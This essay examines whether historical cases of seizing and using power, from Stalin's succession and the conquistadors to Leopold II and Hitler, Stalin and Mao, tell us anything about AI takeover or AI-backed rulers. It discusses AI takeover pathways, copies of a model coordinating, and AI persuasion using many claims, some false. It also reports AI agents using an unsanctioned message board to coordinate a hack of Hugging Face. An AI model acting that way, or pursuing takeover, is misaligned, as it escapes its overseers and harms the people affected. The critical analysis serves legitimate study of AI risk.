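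Where parliaments checked the monarch, the monarch's ability made no detectable difference. Ottinger and Voigtländer suggest that strong parliaments may have protected northern European states from the effects of inbreeding. The leader deaths after 1945 showed the same pattern, in very different countries and with an unrelated source of chance. This pattern seems to be the most robust finding in this literature, at least for economic growth and the success of states. *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, by Smith and Gray, has since adapted the shuffling test for pre-modern rulers, which offers a way to check the pattern without relying on family trees.

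### Eight runs of the same contest

These studies are all about what difference it makes who has power. To find out how much chance affects who gets it, we would want to run the same contest several times, as Lenski did with his bacteria. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported doing this with pop songs.

Salganik and his colleagues built a website called Music Lab and recruited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so each was a separate run of the same contest. In the first experiment the songs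 appeared in a grid in no particular order, while in the second the website listed them by popularity, which made it much easier to follow earlier visitors' choices.

The choices of visitors who couldn't see download counts showed how much people liked each song when they judged it alone. In the worlds with download counts, the popular songs took a larger share of the downloads, and which songs became popular varied more from one world to another. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the ones in between could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro. It ranked 26th of the 48 songs among people who judged alone, but came first in one world and 40th in another.

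Watts also reported that a song among the five best had only about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five. Even so, success is fairly good evidence of quality. If half of the top five places go to the five best songs, the other 43 songs share the remaining two or three, so each has only about a 6 per cent chance of getting one. One of the five best songs is therefore about 8 to 9 times as likely as any other song to finish in the top five. Learning that a song finished there raises the chance that it is one of the five best from about 10 per cent to about 50 per cent.

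In a follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed visitors false figures that reversed the songs' popularity rankings. Most songs kept some of the popularity or obscurity they had been falsely given, but the very best recovered in the long run.

As in Frank's simulations, the winners tend to be good but are often not the best. If the Soviet succession worked the same way, Stalin might even have been like the song "Lockdown", and in another run of the 1920s Zinoviev might have won, with observers explaining just as confidently why he was bound to.

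But a market for songs is a weak model of a struggle for a state. Teenagers followed the crowd because popularity was a hint about quality, or because they wanted to hear what others were hearing. An official in 1927 had a more pressing reason to back the likely winner, because backing the loser could end his career. That would make politics snowball faster than the charts. But rivals can also combine to stop a leading politician, and nothing like that can happen with songs or with the balls in the urn. Music Lab's visitors could also download as many songs as they liked, and a song's success didn't remove the other 47 from the list, whereas a successful politician can remove his rivals. These differences have opposing effects, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how unpredictable the succession was.

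### Getting power and using it

The evidence that individuals matter comes from people who already had power. Jones and Olken studied what happened when leaders died in office. Their results would be the same whether those leaders had gained power through intelligence, ruthlessness or luck. The study of monarchs does measure a trait, but it works because princes inherited the throne whether they were clever or dull.

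The reader who answered Patel could therefore accept every result about leaders' effects and still doubt that we can learn from rulers what brings people to power. Testing whether we can would require accidents that affected people who were still competing for power. In many separate cases, one contender would have to gain control of appointments by chance while an otherwise similar contender did not. Lenin's choice of a general secretary doesn't provide such a test, because it was deliberate and happened only once.

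## Whether cases of human power apply to AI systems

Even a thousand cases of people becoming general secretary by accident would be evidence only about people. Patel brought up Stalin because he wanted to know what a very intelligent machine could do, but the fact that something usually brings a person power doesn't imply that it would bring an AI system power.

AI systems resemble people in some ways and differ in others, so a general argument about how similar they are doesn't get us far. It is more useful to take one case at a time and do three things:

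1. Name the mechanism that produced the outcome.
2. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
3. Ask whether each condition would hold for an AI system.

Whether Stalin's case applies to AI depends on why he won. If he won because he gave provincial secretaries their jobs and they voted for him in return, the secretaries had to know who had appointed them, believe that he could dismiss them, and have votes to give. Hardly any of these conditions hold for software that screens job applicants, since the people it selects may not even know it exists. But Harris thinks the secretaries backed the leadership because it protected them from feuds and elections. That required only officials with a problem and somebody who could solve it, and an AI system that made managers' lives easier might win their support in much the same way.

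Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets out how several AI catastrophes might unfold step by step and pairs each with a historical precedent. The precedent for a sudden AI takeover is the Chilean coup of 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had increased its vote to 44 per cent. Chin notes that the plotters organized in secret and that the coup was hard to prevent or reverse. The difference Chin mentions is that humans carried out the whole coup, though an AI might conceivably organize one remotely. But the coup worked because its leaders already commanded the armed forces and soldiers obeyed them. An AI would first have to acquire that kind of command, and the Chilean case doesn't show how it could.

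### Patel's argument that power rests on trust

Patel thinks a president is powerful because many people accept his authority and work together under it. This depends on at least three conditions. First, one person can do very little alone, so a ruler needs other people's work. Second, those people have aims of their own, so he has to give them reasons to cooperate. Third, his rivals are roughly as able as he is, so he can't just outwit everyone. Patel's readers doubted that these conditions would hold for an artificial superintelligence.

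Several people said that humans differ very little from each other in intelligence compared with the gap between humans and an artificial superintelligence (ASI). One suggested that comparing humans with lions might be more informative than comparing physicists with presidents.

The Swedish data suggested a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and political power. If that relationship were linear, someone would need to be 28 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence for their expected power to be 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, the level of the most powerful person in 100 million. The most intelligent person alive is only a little over 6 above. An ASI might be the equivalent of 28 above, if the scale means anything that far out, but nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear. A weak correlation among humans is therefore compatible with an ASI having enormous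 power or very little.

The comparison between humans and lions supports both sides. Humans control where lions live, which suggests that a large enough gap in intelligence matters a great deal. But a lone human without weapons usually loses to a lion. Humans dominate lions because generations of people accumulated weapons, fences and organizations, which is close to Patel's point about groups. Humans also never depended on equipment owned by lions to stay alive, whereas an ASI would start out on computers that belong to somebody.

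A second reply is that copies of an AI system can serve as its followers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's post pointed out that a developer can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. Thousands of copies, identical except for their immediate context, might pursue a shared goal in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. Stalin had to worry that the officials he promoted would turn on him. If the copies did share a goal, an AI system would mostly avoid that problem and would have much less need for authority and trust.

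That condition may not hold, because two copies of one model might work for competing companies and have opposite instructions. But AI agents can organize themselves without anyone telling them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. They did this without holding office or having a popular following, though they still needed computers that people owned.

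### What the persuasion experiments add

Another reader asked Patel to imagine an election in which one candidate could talk to every voter individually and the other could not. An AI system could have those conversations, but this ability would matter much more if the system were also persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a human or an AI tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text conversation, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinions by 8.3 points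 more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, its advantage disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its conversations normally contained about 37 checkable claims, but only about 12 under these limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that the AI won more by quickly producing many claims, some of them false, than by being exceptionally eloquent.

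In the last experiment, professional canvassers and an AI each tried to get people to donate part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

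However, an AI could repeat its conversations cheaply. Conversations in the policy experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. A canvasser who talked for seven hours a day could hold 30 of that length, so a thousand canvassers would need a thousand days to speak to 30 million voters once. With enough computers, an AI could do it in a week. But somebody would have to get 30 million people to talk to it for 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants. A rival campaign could also use AI, and the two campaigns' effects might largely cancel out.

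The experiments also compared AI with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that its advantage may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust, and Patel had that kind of trust in mind. Persuading people to agree with a policy is also much easier than getting them to obey orders.

Still, the results count against one part of Patel's argument. He wrote that AI systems are getting smarter through training on tasks like coding, and that skill at such tasks correlates only weakly with power. The correlation is weak among people partly because someone who spends twenty years on physics can't also spend them on politics, but a single model doesn't face that choice. The persuaders in these experiments were general-purpose models, including ones that companies sell for programming, and they needed only a prompt to outperform world-champion debaters at persuasion.

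It is less clear who would gain power from this. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest it might be whoever can afford the best systems, or the companies that decide which positions their models argue for. In both cases AI would mainly add to the power of people who already have some, which fits Patel's view.

### Individuals and groups

Patel's comparison of individuals with groups makes his argument less reassuring than it first seems. He attributes the link between national IQ and how nations fare to the spillover effects of intelligence. He says smarter societies save more, cooperate more, and can build things like semiconductors that no individual could.

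Many of the national IQ figures come from compilations by the psychologist Richard Lynn, and critics object that some countries' scores rest on small or unrepresentative samples. Better schools and nutrition also raise test scores, so wealth probably causes part of the correlation. But even without IQ data, we know that groups can do things individuals can't. If that is also true of AI, a large population of cooperating AIs might be very powerful even if no single one would be.

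Inventors like Richard Trevithick, Patel's example of a brilliant inventor who died poor, helped make Britain powerful without becoming powerful themselves, because other people owned the mines and factories. AI systems that did brilliant technical work might similarly enrich their owners, provided the owners kept control of the systems and what they produced. Trevithick was in no position to take over the mines, but Patel's critics doubt that people could keep an ASI in a similar position, so his example can't settle whether owners would keep control.

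Patel's argument works best against the idea that one brilliant AI, starting with nothing, could talk its way to power. It is much weaker when applied to a large number of AIs that companies and governments have already given computers, money and access to customers.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, published *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. It offers three counterexamples to the view that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined.

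Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave Portugal several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo inferred that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place, and is fighting itself. Cortés had to defeat an army that the governor of Cuba sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war. Kokotajlo also thought that the conquerors' advantages were modest. Their technology helped, but he doubted that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guessed that the difference was skill in strategy and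 diplomacy, which the conquerors had from experience. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done.

If Kokotajlo is right, an AI could take power without godlike weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything. He suggested imagining a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

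Kokotajlo expected readers to say that he had cherry-picked his cases. He replied that three such conquests by people from one small region within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence. He had also predicted from the first two cases that he would find a third, and had never heard of Albuquerque until he looked for one. This is a better check than most people make, but he was looking for a success. He was also wrong to suggest that the conquistadors had few failures. Pizarro turned back from two earlier expeditions. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the army sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513.

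The failures also suggest that the successes required a capital and a ruler that an invader could seize, which the Aztec and Inca empires had. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor, killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553 and kept most of their territory for another three centuries.

Matthew Barnett and other critics argued that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Kokotajlo replied that epidemics can't have reduced the American empires' strength by more than about 90 per cent, so a force that beat an opponent once 10,000 times its size still beat one 1,000 times its size, which is remarkable. Barnett thought that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people also loses its chain of command. Another reader interpreted this as a 99.9 per cent fall in power, which would reduce the ratio from 10,000 to 10.

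The historical evidence partly supports both. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, but the population took most of a century and several more epidemics to fall by 90 per cent, so Kokotajlo's figure overstates the losses at the time of the conquest. But disease damaged the chain of command even though most people survived. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac within months of his accession, and an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

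Kokotajlo also pointed out that disease didn't help Albuquerque. That is a fair reply, but Albuquerque took ports that his ships could supply and defend, not an empire. His conquest was the smallest of the cases as well as the only one without an epidemic.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the argument. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had roughly 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of native soldiers, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The historian Matthew Restall treats disease and divisions among native peoples as the Spaniards' two great advantages. Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy was central, and asks why some ambitious local ruler didn't exploit the Spaniards' divisions instead. To some extent the Tlaxcalans did use the Spaniards to help destroy the Aztecs, and they kept special privileges for generations. The small Spanish force still gained most of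 the benefits, but it needed a large native army to win the war.

Some readers thought he had underestimated the Spaniards' horses and steel, and one cited a military historian who put American military technology thousands of years behind that of comparable societies in the Old World. At Cajamarca, Pizarro's men killed thousands of Atahualpa's attendants, and no Spaniard died. The Spaniards certainly had a considerable advantage that day, but most of the attendants were lightly armed or unarmed, so the massacre is evidence for the importance of surprise as much as steel.

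Kokotajlo has barely changed his mind. He first added that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this caveat after reading three history books and wrote that the original argument had held up well. He lists the post that made the argument among the three most worth reading in *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, a collection of his posts. He has also admitted to vaguely worrying that the conquistadors simply got lucky.

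The table lists what the conquests seem to have needed and whether an AI system would have it.

| Condition | In the conquests | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Allies with their own reasons to help | Essential in Mexico and important in Peru | Likely, since companies and states want AI's help against their rivals |
| A centre to seize | Present in Mexico and Peru, absent in southern Chile | True of some computer networks and power grids, less true of whole societies |
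| Opponents who have never faced such an attack | Largely true in the Americas | Partly true, though people have been discussing AI takeover for years |
| Better weapons | Present, but people dispute how much better | Unclear |
| An epidemic or other disaster | Present in Mexico and Peru, not in Asia | Not by default |
| Freedom from control by superiors | Cortés defeated the army sent to arrest him | Doubtful while people can cut off its computers |

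None of these objections refutes the claim that a small force *can* take over a much larger society, since one case is enough to prove it. They do more to weaken the claim that small advantages are enough, because the conquerors also had allies, surprise and, in the Americas, an epidemic. The last condition seems to me the most doubtful for AI, because people might be able to switch an AI system off, and the governor of Cuba had no comparable way to stop Cortés.

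### What a catalogue of analogies can show

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) draws on many cases instead of studying three conquests closely. It describes thirteen ways an ASI could go wrong and gives historical or biological precedents for each. The section on takeovers alone includes Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans, the Bolsheviks, the Manchu conquest of China, the East India Company, and invasive species such as the brown tree snakes of Guam. Miller wrote the paper with extensive help from AI, which he considers significant in itself.

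Such variety can answer an objection to a single case. The Norman conquest of England, for example, is a good reply to the claim that small forces win only when smallpox helps them. William's army had a few thousand men, and the English had much the same diseases and fairly similar weapons. A catalogue can also suggest mechanisms that a reader thinking only of conquest would miss. Miller describes the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. Its designers in 1989 assumed that everyone using it would be trustworthy, and it is now too important to switch off. An AI system could become impossible to remove for the same reason.

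But a list of successful takeovers can't show how often attempts succeed, because it leaves out the ones that failed. Miller could probably have filled his section whether one attempt in ten succeeded or one in a thousand. His list includes the Scramble for Africa, but a list of failures would include Italy's defeat by Ethiopia at Adwa in 1896 and General Kornilov's attempt to take Petrograd about two months before the Bolsheviks succeeded. In a comment on the essay, Miller agreed that it "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses".

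His cases also involve different mechanisms from the one he wants to illustrate. He uses Pizarro's conquest to show what a small, cognitively superior system can do, but there is no good reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Incas. They had horses, steel, a divided opponent, and Cortés's example. The conquest is evidence about those advantages, and it applies to intelligence only if intelligence would provide similar ones.

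Miller also describes Sam Altman's return as chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023, five days after the board removed him, as a small-scale preview of an ASI that has become irreplaceable. By Miller's own account, more than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his team. So Altman regained his job through many people's willingness to follow him, which is what Patel says power consists of.

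One of Miller's examples already involves an AI system, so we don't need an analogy to apply it to AI. When OpenAI tried to replace its model GPT-4o, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company kept it available. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, soon after Miller's essay appeared, so users' attachment only delayed the shutdown. This is only one case, and GPT-4o wasn't trying to stay available.

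### The nuclear comparison

Writers on AI governance more often study one history in detail, that of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is much harder to detect than uranium.

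Hatz replies that many uses of the comparison don't depend on close similarity. It can supply concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance through superintelligence. It can also help people avoid repeating plans that failed. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, apparently because it would have preserved America's lead. Similarly radical proposals for AI are also easier to raise because governments once seriously discussed such control.

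These uses require different amounts of evidence. A concept can be useful even if nothing like it ever happened, and one example is enough to show that governments have considered a radical idea. Warnings need more evidence, because we can't know that a plan would fail again unless we know why it failed.

Some of the works Hatz reviewed do apply the transfer test. Nuclear inspectors can limit the spread of weapons partly because making a bomb requires scarce materials that they can track. Girish Sastry and his co-authors suggest that advanced computer chips could play a similar role in AI, since they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They also note that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which nobody can do with a bomb. Comparing specific features in this way is more informative than calling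 AI "like" or "unlike" nuclear weapons.

The nuclear literature also improves on Miller's catalogue by including successes as well as failures. Benjamin Boudreaux and his co-authors contrast the Baruch Plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did much better. They think the treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and had a common interest in keeping the bomb from others. That suggests a condition to look for with AI, though two cases are too few to establish it.

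But the 43 works don't provide 43 separate cases, because they mostly cover the same few decades. According to Hatz, some of their authors acknowledge that they have a sample of one and can't observe what would otherwise have happened.

Historical cases of human power apply best to AI where the actors would still be human. Toby Ord, for example, argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI laboratory's key ideas would leak even under very strict security. His argument depends on people who know the secrets and have a reason to pass them on, and AI companies employ many people who know secrets. Nuclear history is much less useful for predicting what an ASI would do, because uranium, unlike an ASI, can't try to persuade its inspectors.

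## Whether past rulers show how people would use power backed by AI

Past rulers should tell us more about a person who commanded an ASI than about a machine with aims of its own, because that person would still be human. The main question here is how power affects the person who has it.

In 2026 Seth Herd and a pseudonymous writer called cousin_it debated this on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. They revised their drafts in response to each other for about ten rounds before publishing, and still disagreed. Both would prefer that nobody built an artificial superintelligence (ASI), or that it followed human morality instead of somebody's orders. If it does follow orders, cousin_it wants many people to own one, because he expects a few overlords to mistreat everyone else. Herd is more afraid of wide ownership, because sooner or later an owner might use AI to make a weapon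 that nobody could stop. He makes his case at length in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026).

### One king and two countries

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse when power was more absolute and less accountable. His best example is Leopold II, King of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. In Belgium, Leopold reigned alongside an elected parliament, which restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession. His agents set quotas for rubber, and soldiers killed or mutilated people when their villages fell short. Nobody had counted the population, and estimates of the deaths range from 1.5 million to 15 million.

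This comparison answers part of the objection from contingency because both countries had the same ruler. Leopold became king only because an elder brother had died as a baby, so another man could easily have reigned. But that accident can't explain why he treated Belgium and the Congo so differently, and neither can his upbringing or intelligence on their own.

The rest of the objection still stands, because the comparison shows only how *Leopold's* conduct varied with his power. His brother might have ruled both countries decently. To show that unaccountable power generally makes rulers behave worse, we would need many rulers who each governed one group that could hold them to account and another that could not.

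Belgium and the Congo differed in much more than accountability. The Congo had wild rubber, which became extremely valuable once cars and bicycles had pneumatic tyres. Leopold never went there, and most Europeans of his time considered Africans inferior. Parliament also deserves much of the credit for how Belgians fared, so their situation doesn't simply show what Leopold chose.

| Comparison | What stays roughly the same | What happened |
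|---|---|---|
| Belgium and the Congo under Leopold | The ruler | He treated the Congolese far worse |
| The Congo before and after Belgium took it from Leopold in 1908 | The place and its people | The worst abuses declined, but forced labour continued |
| Leopold's Congo and the neighbouring French Congo | The region, the crop and the period | Rubber companies committed similar abuses in both |

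The French case suggests that the abuse did not depend on Leopold's character. France was a republic whose government answered to French voters, but the people who gathered the rubber had no vote. Abuse therefore seems to depend on whether a government answers to the particular people it might harm. The change after 1908 is weaker evidence than it looks, because rubber from Asian plantations was beginning to replace wild rubber anyway.

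### Famines in India before and after independence

cousin_it also says that India had regular famines under British rule, which killed many millions, and that they stopped instantly with independence and never returned. This is roughly right about the largest famines. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people, and nothing comparable has happened in India since 1947.

But the timing fits his explanation less well than he suggests. India had about five very deadly famines between 1870 and 1947, and four of them came before 1909. Railways and the relief rules that the British adopted in the 1880s probably helped make famines rarer after that. If famines had continued at the average rate for 1870 to 1947, the chance of none in the 79 years since independence would be about 0.6 per cent. At the rate for 1909 to 1947, when there was one, it would be about 12 per cent. So famines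 clearly became rarer, but much of the decline may have come decades before the British left.

Independence alone didn't prevent famine elsewhere. Tens of millions of people starved in China between 1959 and 1961. East Bengal left the British Empire on the same day as India and later became Bangladesh, where a famine in 1974 killed at least 26,000 people by the official count and perhaps more than a million. The economist Amartya Sen credited India's record on famine to elections and a free press, which gave its governments strong reasons to act. His explanation fits the contrast with China, but Bangladesh had held an election the year before its famine.

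The example also does little to support giving everyone a powerful AI. Indians gained influence over a shared government, whereas Herd worries that wide ownership of AI would let each person invent weapons. cousin_it replies that other people's AIs would improve defences at the same time, so someone could cure a virus made in a basement. He may be right, but the history of Indian famines doesn't help us judge that.

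### Why more cases would not answer Herd

Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together. But he concludes that historical leaders offer only "tangential evidence" about someone with an obedient ASI, because no past ruler was secure, well informed and free of rivals. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured. He needed his subjects' labour, and he depended on advisers with reasons to deceive him. Herd illustrates the last problem with a Soviet regional party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. The official met his target by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed afterwards, and then killed himself.

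This objection differs from the one about contingency. If Stalin's victory was partly luck, we can study other successions, and the luck will tend to average out. But studying more rulers won't tell us how a secure one would behave if every ruler on record was insecure. Herd is in effect applying the test for whether a case transfers to AI, and he finds the conditions behind most past cruelty would be missing.

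But past rulers differed in how secure they were, so we can at least ask whether the more secure ones behaved better. Stalin's record counts against Herd's theory. Stalin forced through collectivization after defeating his rivals, and in 1937 and 1938, when no one in the party could challenge him, his police shot nearly 700,000 people. Herd could answer, perhaps correctly, that Stalin still feared plots and a coming war. But if any cruel ruler counts as not yet secure enough, no historical case can count against the theory. A commenter on *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* made the same objection, comparing this defense to saying "the real dictatorship has never been tried".

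### Whether secure power would improve people

Herd argues that secure power "probably purifies". He thinks most people wish others more good than ill and behave worse mainly when they are competing or afraid. In his view, a ruler with an ASI would have no rivals, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself, and would have centuries to reflect with an honest adviser. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, though he stresses that his estimates are unreliable.

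Herd thinks history can't settle the matter, so he relies on psychology, which he says supports him indirectly. But his objection to history applies to psychology too. Psychologists have studied students who control small sums of money for an hour and managers who can lose their jobs, but nobody with absolute power and no fear of death. If Stalin is too different from an AI-backed ruler to tell us much, so are these students and managers. Herd may be right that people tend to be kinder when they feel safe, but he extends that finding much further than any historian would extend the case of Stalin. His main historical example isn't strong either. He argues that Russian nobles mistreated their serfs for money far more often than for pleasure, but acknowledges that he knows about the period only from asking AI models.

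Even if Herd is right about the nobles, his critics think this doesn't prove enough. The commenter who compared his view to untried dictatorship argued that a person who hurts others for a small profit is already evil, even without enjoying it. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to someone whose ASI could produce almost anything. That would remove one motive for cruelty, but it doesn't show that the ruler would start to care about people he had been willing to hurt.

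A ruler backed by AI could certainly be generous while giving up very little. If the ruler had a million times the world's present output and gave away 0.01% of it, everyone else would share a hundred times what the world produces now. cousin_it replies that rulers have other urges besides charity, including the urge to lord it over people, and an ASI would make that easy to satisfy as well. He adds that a ruler who doesn't need people may still want something they have. The early United States had little need of Native Americans' labour, but it wanted their land. Herd would say that someone with galaxies to spare needn't take anybody's land. That seems a reasonable reply about resources, but it doesn't cover a wish for obedience or admiration. Another reader pointed out that many people today are physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them, which Herd called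 a good point.

Other commenters doubted that comfort leads to moral growth at all. One imagined a three-year-old overlord who got everything he asked for and never faced a difficulty unless he requested it, and it's hard to be confident that he would grow up well. The same commenter suspected that Herd was relying on time. If there is some small chance each day that the ruler will ask for help in becoming wiser, he will ask eventually, but he might first do something that closes his mind for good.

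Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that he begins the kind of reflection Herd hopes for and never turns back, and a 1 per cent chance that he orders an adviser that always agrees with him and never changes the order. After 300 years, one of these has almost certainly happened. The chance that the good one came first is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01) = 2/3

Giving him a thousand years instead doesn't improve it. What matters is how the two chances compare, and Herd has no data on either.

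Herd argues in the main text of his essay that a highly capable ASI wouldn't flatter its owner unless told to, and that people who seize power are unlikely to blind themselves deliberately. But in a note he concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this tendency will lead them to tell their ASI to flatter them. cousin_it makes almost the same argument from history, saying that rulers have always wanted yes-men. If they are right, the ASI may not remain an honest adviser for long, and much of Herd's optimism depends on its being one.

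### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Herd makes an exception for truly sadistic or callous people, who he thinks would produce horrible outcomes with an ASI. He guesses that they make up less than 1 per cent of people, but accepts that they are more common among the powerful. If 1 per cent of people are malevolent and they are ten times as likely as others to reach the top, about 9 per cent of those at the top will be malevolent.

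In a 2020 essay, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that people with strongly malevolent traits (manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism) are especially dangerous in positions of power, and that advanced technology could make them more so. Their main examples were Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They proposed developing tests for malevolence that people couldn't cheat, and Althaus later suggested using these tests to keep malevolent people out of a few very influential jobs, including the leadership of top AI companies.

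The three dictators were chosen because of how many people died under them, so this is selection on the outcome. Whether they are good evidence depends on how common malevolence is among dictators in general, which nobody has measured. Suppose all three were malevolent. We should expect this if only malevolent rulers commit atrocities on that scale. If malevolence makes no difference, the three are like dictators picked at random, and all three are likely to be malevolent only if most dictators are.

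| Share of all dictators who are malevolent | Chance that three picked at random all are | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8 |
| 80% | 51% | 2 |

Three cases could therefore be strong evidence or almost none. If mostly ruthless people win the struggle for power, the bottom row may be closest to the truth. The table's figures also depend on historians being able to recognize malevolence independently of the atrocities. If they would call anyone who killed millions malevolent, the ratio falls to 1. American psychiatrists have a rule against diagnosing public figures they haven't examined, and Althaus himself says that Stalin often managed to seem modest to the people around him.

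One commenter on the essay thought institutions explain dictators' behaviour better than personality does. He drew on *The Dictator's Handbook*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, which argues that a ruler who needs the support of only a few generals or party bosses can stay in power by rewarding them at everyone else's expense. Dictators commonly purge officers and split up the army, and many who do so probably take no pleasure in cruelty. A ruler who refuses to purge his generals may not survive, and his successor will learn from that. Both sides agreed that this might explain why rulers kill their colleagues, but not why Stalin or Mao let millions of peasants die.

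The commenter also cited research by the political scientist James Vreeland on 109 dictatorships from 1985 to 1996. Torture was somewhat worse in those that allowed more than one party, with an average score of 3.1 compared with 2.8. This makes more sense if rulers use torture to police dissent, which is more common where some dissent is legal. It would be surprising if torture mainly reflected a ruler's sadism, since one would expect sadists to ban opposition.

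A researcher working with Althaus replied that the data began long after Hitler, Stalin and Mao died, and that the difference was only about 0.3 standard deviations, which leaves plenty of room for personality to matter. The commenter found this convincing. The evidence may be weaker still, because the 967 observations are yearly scores, about nine for each dictatorship. If a dictatorship's scores in different years correlate at 0.8, and few countries changed whether they allowed parties, the 967 observations hold only about as much information as 130 independent ones. The reported test statistic of 4.4 would then fall to about 1.6, which could easily arise by chance.

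The researcher also had a good reason for concentrating on three men. He accepted that they were a tiny sample, but believed they accounted for a large portion of all deaths in mass killings and famines. These three would mislead us about how the average dictator behaves, but if a handful of rulers cause most of the harm, a study of average dictators would miss most of what we want to prevent. The three cases show that such harm can happen, but not that screening leaders for malevolence would have prevented it, because that depends on who would have replaced them.

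### The people a ruler could not do without

The most useful lesson from history here may be that no ruler governs alone, which is the starting point of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers. These people could refuse orders they considered illegal or wrong, and AI could replace them with systems that obey one person.

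The argument rests on more than one man's career. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, as long as the rest of the army stayed out. Established democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Nicolae Ceaușescu controlled nearly everything in Romania in December 1989, but he fell within days once the army stopped defending him. In Moscow in August 1991, the men who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev gave up after their special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament.

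The pattern is much older than modern armies. Freestone's *The perennial alignment problem* cites Aristotle's observation that the ordinary men who rowed Athens's warships had become indispensable to the city. It also describes the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's account of early human groups, in which coalitions of weaker men killed tyrannical leaders in their sleep.

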